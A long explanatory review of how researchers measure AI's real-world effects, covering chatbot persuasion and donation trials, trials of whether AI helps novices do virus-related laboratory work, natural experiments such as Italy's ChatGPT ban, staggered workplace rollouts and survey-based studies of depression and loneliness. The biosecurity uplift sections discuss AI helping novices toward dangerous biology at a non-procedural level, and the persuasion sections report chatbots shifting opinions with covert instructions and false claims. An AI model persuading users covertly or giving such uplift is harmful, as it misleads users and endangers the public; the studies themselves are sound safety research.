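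The 21-point figure applies to people who have a persuasive conversation. If only 5% of a chatbot's users had one, the average shift across all users would be 0.05 × 21, or about 1 point. Survey experiments can't measure how many users would have such a conversation on their own, because they make every participant have one.

Even this trial probably produced more exposure than ordinary use would. Velez and colleagues paid people $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. When only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject after five weeks, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the app. On the other hand, a company could seek a larger effect by training a model to persuade or telling it to argue harder. Users might notice, since even the trial's restrained instructions made people rate the chatbot as more biased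 and less worth recommending. A one-point shift could also decide a close election, and the interval does not exclude a three-point shift.

### From opinions to donations

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to give away real money, since people can report a new opinion in a survey without giving anything up. They randomly assigned 2,888 people to a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children.

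Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The fundraisers were experienced and could win prizes of up to £1,000, but they had to type and might do better face to face.

Three related experiments on policy opinions by the same team suggest why AI had the advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A larger donation alone is therefore not evidence that the donor was well informed.

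The effects mostly faded. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning participants another £1, and neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. In the policy experiments, AI's effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A brief effect may be enough for a charity that collects the money at once, but a campaign that wants votes months later needs a lasting one.

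### Why trials can't measure the worst harms

Researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot they expect to cause serious harm, such as suicide or psychosis. They can study milder effects if participants consent and the researchers limit the risks. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, held weekly debriefings, and provided information about relationships with AI. Velez and colleagues set up instant alerts about unsafe conversations so the team could step in.

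If these precautions work, the trial will understate the harm that the same model would do in ordinary use without them. Consent can also make a trial understate persuasion. Participants in the basic-income trial, for example, knew they might encounter persuasive information and could be on their guard. Kirk and colleagues also enrolled only adults, while some lawsuits against chatbot companies concern the deaths of minors.

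Rare harms would be hard to detect even if no ethical limits applied. Suppose a serious harm strikes 1 in 100,000 people a month without a chatbot and 2 in 100,000 with one. Among 100 million users, that is 1,000 additional people a month. A month-long trial with 2,000 people would most likely see no cases at all. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

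n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00001 + 0.00002) / (0.00002 − 0.00001)² ≈ 2.4 million

Milder outcomes, such as loneliness or reliance, are common enough to measure in a few thousand people, but they are only indirect measures of serious harm. A model could increase reliance without ever causing a death, and it could endanger a few people even if average loneliness stays the same.

Researchers have more freedom to reduce exposure than to increase it. A company could randomly give some users a new safeguard while the rest keep the existing product, provided that it doesn't already know the safeguard works. With millions of users, such a trial could detect rare harms, if the company had a reliable way to learn of them. Tappin also points to deactivation experiments, already used to study social media, in which researchers ask existing users to stop for a while and compare them with people who carry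 on. Such an experiment would test heavy use directly, without asking anyone to use a chatbot more. However, people who rely on a chatbot for support could be worse off when they lose it.

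## Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous work

Since researchers can't have people use a chatbot to build a biological weapon, they ask volunteers to do safe work that requires similar skills, and give a random half of them AI. These uplift trials measure a change in what people could do, as METR's trials with developers did, but here a large gain would be worrying. The trials provide evidence about possible harm rather than harm that has occurred, because AI could double novices' success in the laboratory even if none of them ever attempted an attack.

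Most of these trials concern biology, where tests of the models alone have become less reassuring. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities in early 2025. That result did not show whether a novice using such a model could do the work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question, which the research non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. It enrolled 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. After four hours of training in how to use AI, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants then had 39 four-hour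 sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions for reaching them. The materials were low-risk, but the tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main outcome, which Active Site published in advance, was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who assessed the results did not. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not how much the public products would have helped.

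| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Core task: growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Extra task: measuring liquids accurately | 78% | 82% |
| Extra task: measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The first row compares five people with four, and its P-value is 0.759. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The gain closest to significance was in growing cells (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that gain was significant (80% with AI against 63% without). But this comparison leaves out people who quit, and having AI may have affected who quit.

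### Why more progress need not mean more finishers

Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each participant got. The AI group was ahead at all 22 steps except the last step of assembling DNA. Using a statistical model of this progress, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they sound, because they give only the probability that the effect was above zero, however small. With the weak prior assumptions used in this model, 81% corresponds roughly to a one-sided P-value of 0.19, and 96% to 0.04. The analysis was also exploratory, and the same people attempted all the tasks, so the results for different tasks are not independent evidence.

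Even so, AI may well have helped people progress without visibly raising the number who finished. When a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, both groups score close to zero, and this floor effect makes a real difference between them hard to see. Suppose 50% of people get halfway without AI and 65% with it, and one in ten of those who get halfway finish in either group. Then 5% finish without AI and 6.5% with it, or about four people and five people in groups of 76. In more than a quarter of such trials, the AI group would have fewer finishers by chance.

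The same pattern would appear if AI helped people start but not finish. Only nine people finished in total, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the control group finished, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (to a completion rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut completion by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

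The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate. Of the 77 novices with AI, 4 finished, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13% for the share who would finish. Most novices like these would therefore not finish within eight weeks, even with the best models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

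### Knowing and doing

Novices gained far more from AI when the work took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to several models did better than those with only the internet on seven of eight problem sets. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the study had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

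The study's headline figure, that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The design was also less rigorous than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating in a fixed order between working with AI and without it. The other 47 mostly did one coding task each, either with AI or without it. The gain is probably too large to be explained by these weaknesses alone, but much of the evidence comes from ten people.

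AI helped on all but one set of problems, on which participants scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. Both groups received the key scientific paper for that set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, which may be where AI would have been most useful.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) uses "real uplift" to mean a gain in practical ability rather than knowledge. In its pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. If AI had no effect, a split at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After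 a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished, but a chemical test confirmed the product for only three and two of them, respectively. Experts had also helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because AI has little room to help with a task that most people can finish without it. They recommended choosing a task that very few people could finish without AI. Active Site's trial used such a task, but hardly anyone could finish it with AI either. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommended dividing the work into parts that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous part. This would help with a task as hard as Active Site's, where people could not try to produce the virus until they had succeeded in growing cells.

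#### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire by doing a job, may explain the gap between performance on the computer and in the laboratory. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

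Some participants failed because they chose the wrong materials, not because they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, which includes choices that people can make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 12/29 (41%), rather than 12/56 (21%).

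The 29 who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, so we can't conclude that 41% of all participants would have succeeded with correct advice. But the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If wrong advice helped hold people back in 2025, a new trial could find a larger effect.

### How far the results apply

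#### Newer models

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial who works at METR, argues that developers should keep testing each model with benchmarks, while researchers run a large trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. Righetti accepts that the plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not work for openly released models.

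The trials reported so far with 2026 models tested plans rather than laboratory work. Anthropic included two of them in its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the report, virology plans by people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. The newer Opus model did worse than the older one, so some of these differences may be noise. In the other trial, which covered catastrophic scenarios, reviewers judged no plan to be both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

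Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection ran a smaller trial comparing novices who planned with Beam to novices who planned with another model, Kimi K3 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The trial had too few participants for a statistically significant result. Like METR's pilot with Fable 5, it could show only how much more one model helps than another. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

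#### The wrong people

Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices, because they might need help with only one or two steps to do serious damage, while novices are much further from being able to. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In a planning trial that OpenAI ran in 2024, GPT-4 raised the accuracy scores of biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points out of ten and those of students by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

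Righetti agrees that the trial directly covers only the novice threat, and wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts. These will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, original research has no obvious standard for success, and the work needs closer oversight. Until those trials are done, a small effect on novices gives little reassurance about experts.

#### Poor use of the AI

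Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. In Active Site's AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 0.49 and novices with AI scored 0.25.

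Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. People who were struggling may have asked for more help, so this is weak evidence that heavier use is useless. Whether it is a flaw in a trial that participants use AI poorly depends on the trial's purpose. Researchers who want to estimate what ordinary novices can do now should let them use AI as they normally would, while those who want to estimate the worst case should train participants thoroughly and give them better tools.

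#### Volunteers and attackers

Active Site's participants had fixed hours and could not study the tasks at home, whereas a malicious person might work nights for years. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, so their motivation may have differed from that of someone planning an attack. But Active Site gave them a laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to avoid the police.

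The first differences suggest that attackers would succeed more often than volunteers, and the others suggest that they would succeed less often. Neither set shows how much AI would help attackers. Someone with unlimited time might eventually succeed without AI, in which case its main effect would be to save time. In the trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than those without it, which is some sign of this effect.

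### From uplift to harm

To get from uplift to expected harm, one needs at least three quantities:

expected harm = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × damage from a success

An uplift trial informs only the second, and only part of it. Suppose 20 people try to carry out an attack in a decade. One in ten obtains the materials, 5% of those succeed in the laboratory, and one in ten of those manages to release the result. (All these figures are invented.) The expected number of attacks is

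20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01

If AI doubles success in the laboratory to 10%, the expected number of attacks per decade rises to 0.02, or one every 500 years on average. If AI also encourages another 20 people to try, the number doubles again to 0.04. A trial can't detect whether AI encourages more people to try, because the researchers recruit the participants. A decade without a known attack wouldn't reveal much either, even if every attack were recorded, because there would usually be no attacks whether the expected number was 0.01 or 0.04.

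Nobody has measured these other quantities, so researchers have asked forecasters to estimate them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. The median respondent gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median rose to 0.7% when respondents were asked to suppose that a new trial had found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it.

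A fivefold gain in the laboratory slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. This would happen if a third of the risk rose in proportion to novices' success while the rest, such as accidents and attacks by experts, stayed the same: 0.3% × (2/3 + 5 × 1/3) = 0.7%. The forecasters, whose answers are judgments rather than measurements, did not give such a breakdown.

They had also expected much more from AI in the original trial. Their median forecasts were success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. Half the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, a very narrow range given that their previous median for the AI group was five times too high. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how often the 2025 models had given bad advice.

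## Comparisons without randomization

People who rely on AI often refuse to join a trial that might take it away, and few trials last more than a few months. But access sometimes changes without a trial, because a government bans a chatbot, a service breaks down or a company introduces a tool one office at a time. Researchers can then compare people who gained or lost access with people who did not. If nothing changes access, they can use surveys to compare people who chose to use AI with similar people who didn't. All of these methods rely on an assumption where a trial would rely on random assignment.

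### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a country bans a chatbot while its neighbour does not. The figures are the average number of code changes that developers make each week, and they are invented:

| | Before the ban | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 20 | 21 | +1 |
| Neighbour | 18 | 21 | +3 |

Anyone looking only at the first country would conclude that the ban slightly raised output. Anyone comparing the two countries during the ban would conclude that it did nothing. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

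effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Here the result is (21 − 20) − (21 − 18) = −2, so the ban reduced each developer's output by two changes a week. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the countries, such as more skilled developers in one of them, and anything that affects both equally, such as a busy spring.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Under that assumption, the first country would have gone from 20 to 23, though nobody can observe this. The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number or the same percentage. The neighbour's output grew by a sixth. The same percentage growth would have taken the first country to 23.3, so the ban would have reduced its output by 2.3 changes instead of 2.

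### Three analyses of Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and people in Italy lost access for four weeks. Three papers used the ban to study developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

Within three weeks of the start of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Kreitmeir and Raschky reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) that the output of Italian developers had fallen by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which had a larger sample and different results. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed developers for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban began to four weeks after it ended.

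| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban behind the main result | Two working days | Four working days | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a developer released software that day | Whether a developer produced anything that day | Number of new projects, code changes and pull requests each week |
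| Overall result | Releases down about 50% in one group | No clear change | Output down 6.4% |
| Less experienced developers | No separate headline result | More likely to produce something | Output down 15.2% |

The 50% figure is much narrower than "output" suggests, because it covers only releases (finished versions of a program that others can download) and only developers who listed an employer or other organisation. These developers' total activity did not fall. On a typical day, 2.4% of them released something, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points, though the margin of error allows for a relative fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The sample included around 960 such developers in Italy, so the headline depends on roughly 23 missing releases. The researchers also tested four outcomes in two groups of developers, and eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three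 chance of producing at least one significant result even if the ban had no effect.

The two later papers disagree about novices. In the 2024 paper, the share of less experienced developers who produced something on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points during the ban, from an average of about 23%, though this was only borderline significant. Projects also accepted more of the changes these developers proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to ChatGPT's wrong answers or had been distracted by it. Experienced developers' output barely changed, except that they closed slightly fewer bug reports and requests. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices' output fell by 15.2%, with no significant change for anyone else.

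Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge software development. But they still found an 8.7% fall when they looked at only the first week of the ban, so the longer period can't be the whole explanation. The way of counting output can't be either, since the 2024 results for novices were similar when Kreitmeir and Raschky counted actions instead of recording whether there were any. The 2024 paper defined novices as the half of developers who had opened accounts in 2017 or later, while the 2025 paper defined them as the newest quarter. The teams also used different comparison countries and made different adjustments. The 2024 paper's main analysis gave Italy its own straight-line trend, estimated from only eight days of data. Without that trend, the ban appears to have significantly raised output among all Italian developers.

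Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6% increase in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code. That figure compares the weeks after Italy's ban on ChatGPT with the weeks before it, and Italians had access to ChatGPT in both periods. Knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the ban, so the evidence that ChatGPT increases it is weak.

#### People who got around the ban

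Many Italians could keep using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. A comparison between countries then includes people whose access never changed. Roughly,

fall in average output = share who used ChatGPT × share of those who lost it × fall in output for each of them

If 40% of developers used ChatGPT, half of those users lost it, and losing it cut a person's output by 10%, average output would fall by 0.4 × 0.5 × 10% = 2%. With the same shares, a 6.4% fall would mean losing ChatGPT cut a person's output by 32%. That is a large effect for a four-month-old chatbot, so either more developers used and lost it than in this example, or the 6.4% is too high.

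Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion can only make their estimate too small. This is true if evasion takes no time, but Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the fall in releases probably came from developers spending time getting around the ban. In that case it measures the disruption caused by a sudden ban, not the value of ChatGPT.

The check on the first week may not deal with evasion as intended. The check was based on the assumption that few people would have set up a VPN so soon, but the 2023 paper found that Google searches for VPNs in Italy jumped on the first working day after the ban and faded over the next three. The first week may have been when people were busiest looking for a way around the ban.

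Longer bans may not stop use either. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used software to detect ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of scientific papers, and found it more often in countries that prohibit ChatGPT than in those that allow it. The software could not rule out that the text came from other chatbots, but a country with a legal ban is clearly a poor stand-in for one without AI.

Outages leave people less time to find a substitute. Singapore Management University describes a study in which trading in US shares fell by roughly 10% during ChatGPT outages. The researchers checked the news to make sure no other services had failed at the same time. An outage shows what people do when a tool suddenly disappears, but they might adapt if it were gone for months.

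### Testing the assumption of parallel trends

Because nobody can observe how Italy would have changed without the ban, researchers can only check whether it had been moving in step with the comparison countries beforehand. Bonabi and colleagues compared each earlier week with the last week before the ban and found no statistically significant differences. This offers limited reassurance, because seven and eight weeks before the ban, Italian output was 6% to 7% higher, relative to the comparison countries, than it was just before the ban. A shift as large as the estimated effect had already happened without any ban, and the test was not sensitive enough to detect it. Compared with only the last four weeks before the ban, the weekly figures imply a fall of about 4%, not 6.4%.

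Output returned to roughly its earlier level once the ban ended, which is better evidence that the ban had caused the fall. But novices' output stayed 8.5% lower than before. Bonabi and colleagues interpret this as lasting disruption, though an unrelated decline among Italian novices could produce the same result.

Researchers can also pretend that the event happened at another time. Kreitmeir and Raschky reran their 2024 analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier. They also reran it for the week before Easter 2022, because the real ban began shortly before Easter. Most of these placebo effects were close to zero. One exception was that Italian developers had fewer proposed changes accepted in the week just before the ban than in the week before that. The real analysis used that week as its baseline, so a return to normal could explain about half of the improvement it found among novices.

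Another check uses placebo outcomes, which the event should not affect. In the 2023 paper, these included editing a project's wiki pages and adding members to a project, because ChatGPT helps little with either. Neither changed. If they had fallen along with releases, the cause would more likely have been a holiday or some other disturbance than the loss of ChatGPT.

All three papers study a ban in a single country, which creates a problem that these checks can't solve. Their margins of error treat each developer as a separate piece of evidence, but a strike or a school holiday in Italy could change the output of thousands of developers at once. Data from a similar ban in another country would help with this, but adding more developers wouldn't. For the same reason, agreement among three teams studying the same ban would not amount to three independent confirmations. Having several teams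 is still useful because their disagreement shows how much the answer depends on choices that a single paper's margin of error leaves out.

Comparing firms within Italy removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did around 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms. Share prices reflect what investors expect, including further regulation, so this does not mean that the firms produced 9% less.

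#### When nobody can get around a ban

Hua studied the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which was a cleaner event. The US export-control order covered only foreign nationals, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable the model for all its customers to comply, so using a VPN could not restore access. Developers' pull requests also recorded which model they had used. Among the model's former users, the share naming Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%.

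Hua compared developers who used Fable 5 with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, and compared the suspension with the periods before and after it. Another event could have produced a false effect only if it affected Fable 5's users in particular and started and ended on about the same dates as the suspension.

As a placebo test, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5 came out. Nobody had the model in either period, so the difference should have been near zero. It was −2.6 percentage points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the difference is larger than the 1.4-point effect Hua estimated for Fable 5, so even this study could not reliably detect an effect that small.

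### Staggered rollouts

A company that introduces AI one team at a time creates many small natural experiments. Teams still waiting for the tool show what would have happened without it to the teams that already have it. The best-known example is *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. An AI assistant increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

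These figures are for an early assistant, and the working paper came out in April 2023, so 15% is not an estimate of how current models affect support agents.

The key assumption is that the teams would have followed similar trends if none of them had received the tool. *When Less Is More* (2026) makes this assumption about a company whose branches changed their targets for employees' AI use at different times. The assumption would fail if, for instance, managers gave AI first to teams that had just had a bad month. Those teams would probably have recovered anyway, and the recovery would look like a benefit of AI.

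*When Less Is More* also warns that the standard regression can go wrong when effects differ between groups that start at different times. Suppose AI raises a team's output by 10 units in its first month and by 20 in its second, as people learn to use it. Without AI, both teams would produce 100 every month:

| | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, which gets AI in month 1 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
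| Team B, which gets AI in month 2 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Comparing the teams in months 0 and 1 gives the right answer for Team A, (110 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 10. But the standard regression also uses Team A as the comparison group when Team B gets AI, which gives (110 − 100) − (120 − 110) = 0 because Team A is still improving and its gain offsets Team B's. The regression averages the two results and gives an estimate of 5, although AI raised each team's output by at least 10. Newer methods avoid this by using only teams that don't yet have the tool as comparisons, so they can't estimate effects for the period after the last team gets it.

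#### When workers choose the date

At many companies, workers decide for themselves when to start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to rise as they used it more.

Early adopters had already been far more productive than their coworkers, so He and colleagues compared each developer with that developer's own past. This removes fixed differences in skill, but not differences in timing. A developer who takes up AI at the start of a busy project would have produced more that month anyway. He and colleagues consider the evidence strong that AI raised output, but say they can't determine exactly how much.

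The comparison group, developers without AI, may have changed too. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled over the period. If developers without AI spent more time checking their colleagues' extra code, they had less time to write their own, and the gap between the groups would overstate what AI did for its users. Randomly choosing which developers got AI would not remove this spillover, but introducing AI in whole departments that don't review one another's code would reduce it.

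### Imitating a trial with survey data

For many possible harms, such as depression, researchers have no ban or rollout to study and can only compare people who use AI a lot with people who don't. In a method called target trial emulation, they first describe the randomized trial they would have liked to run, including who could join, what each group would do, and when and how they would measure the outcome. They then find existing data that come as close to that trial as possible.

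*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) emulated a trial using surveys of US adults from June 2024 to January 2025. The "treatment" was using generative AI at least several times a week, which 15% of the 19,099 people in the first survey did. The outcome was a later score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After adjustment, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than others, but the association was not significant (confidence interval −0.94 to +0.59).

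Since nobody assigned people to use AI, researchers have to make frequent users and other people comparable afterwards, usually by weighting. If one in five retired people uses AI frequently, for example, each retired frequent user might count five times. Weighting assumes that, among people who are alike in everything the survey measured, nothing else affects both AI use and later depression. A new job could easily violate this assumption. Someone who starts an interesting office job may use AI more and also feel better, which would hide any harm from AI.

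Many frequent users had probably been using AI for months before the first survey. If AI use had already made some of them depressed, their first scores would include that harm, and a study of later changes would miss it. A new trial would avoid this by enrolling people before they started using AI.

#### People who did not come back

Only 3,109 people, or 16.3%, returned for the follow-up. Dropout on this scale can bias the result if the people who leave differ from those who stay, and depression may make people less likely to answer a survey.

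Suppose frequent AI use raises the depression score of one user in ten by 10 points and does nothing to the rest, so the true average effect is 1 point. Suppose also that 16% of unaffected users return but only 4% of those who got worse. Affected users then make up

0.1 × 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.16) ≈ 2.7%

of those who return, and the measured effect is only about 0.27 points, well inside the interval that Perlis and colleagues reported. Weighting by what people said in the first survey can't fix this, because the affected users got worse afterwards.

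Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to increase depression in most US adults, but that they can't rule out harm to vulnerable people. The first conclusion is reasonable for general AI use in 2024, if dropout and unmeasured causes did not hide much of an increase. The survey covered AI use at work, at school and in personal life, so it provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot.

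A useful check is to repeat the adjusted comparison on a placebo outcome, which AI use could not have affected, such as how depressed people were the year before they first tried AI. If AI use predicts that too, the groups differed from the start and the adjustment has not made them comparable.

#### Which came first, loneliness or the chatbot

Repeated surveys can show whether a change in AI use came before or after a change in mood. The year-long survey mentioned earlier, published as *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this in four Western countries. Studies of this kind typically fit two equations:

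later loneliness = a + b × chatbot use now + c × loneliness now

later chatbot use = d + e × loneliness now + f × chatbot use now

If b is positive, people who use chatbots more become lonelier than others who started out equally lonely. If e is positive, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more.

The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. Greater chatbot use predicted greater isolation later when they used a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

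The result may be weaker on the broader scale because a single question picks up short-term changes in feeling that a more stable measure misses. In that case, chatbots may make people feel more isolated without changing their wider social lives. Measurement error could also explain the difference. Suppose lonely people turn to chatbots, the chatbots have no effect, and the single question measures loneliness poorly. If two people give the same answer but one is lonelier, that person will tend to use a chatbot more. Chatbot use will then predict later loneliness because it reflects present loneliness that the question missed. A more reliable measure would miss less of that loneliness, so chatbot use would add less to the prediction, which is consistent with the weaker result on the broader scale.

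The abstract describes the analyses as exploratory and urges caution. The study is fairly good evidence that loneliness and chatbot use are associated over time, but weaker evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

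## Effects on firms, markets and the whole economy

Adding up AI's effects on individual people or companies does not give its effect on society, because one user's gain can be someone else's loss. Suppose a company randomly gives half its customers an AI sales assistant and makes 10 extra sales as a result. Eight of those buyers would otherwise have bought from a rival. The company's trial correctly shows a gain of 10 sales, but total sales in the market rose by only 2.

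Now suppose five competing companies all adopt such an assistant. Each wins 10 sales with it and loses 8 to the others, so each ends up 2 ahead. But each company's trial would show a gain of 10, because the company would make 10 fewer sales without its assistant. Adding up the five trials would give 50 extra sales, although the market gained only 10.

The diverted sales may still have some value if customers switched because the assistant found them something better. To measure the gain to the whole market, researchers would have to randomize by market, for instance by giving the assistant to every shop in some cities and none in others.

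### Seven experiments at an online retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments that a large cross-border shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Six of them randomly assigned consumers to a treatment or control group, and the seventh, on advertising titles, randomly assigned products. Prices were the same in both groups.

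| Where the platform added AI | What the control group had | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A message that no service was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Search in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation of the query | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | Sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing notifications | Human-written messages | Sales up 1.6%, not significant |
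| Titles of Google adverts | The sellers' own titles | Sales down 4.5%, not significant |
| Contesting disputed payments | Human agents | Success rate up 15% |
| Customer service chats | Agents writing in English | Satisfaction up 5.2% with AI translation |

The last two results come from the platform's analysts, who did not report whether the results were statistically significant. One of the study's authors worked for the platform and two were consultants to it.

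The 16.3% estimate for the chatbot has a wide margin of error, from about 5% to 28%, and it compares having some service with having none. In another experiment, customers who had the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than customers served only by humans, but the difference was only borderline significant. The effect of AI-written product descriptions also depended on what was there before. They raised sales by 6.5% for products whose descriptions had fewer than 50 words, and had no significant effect on the rest.

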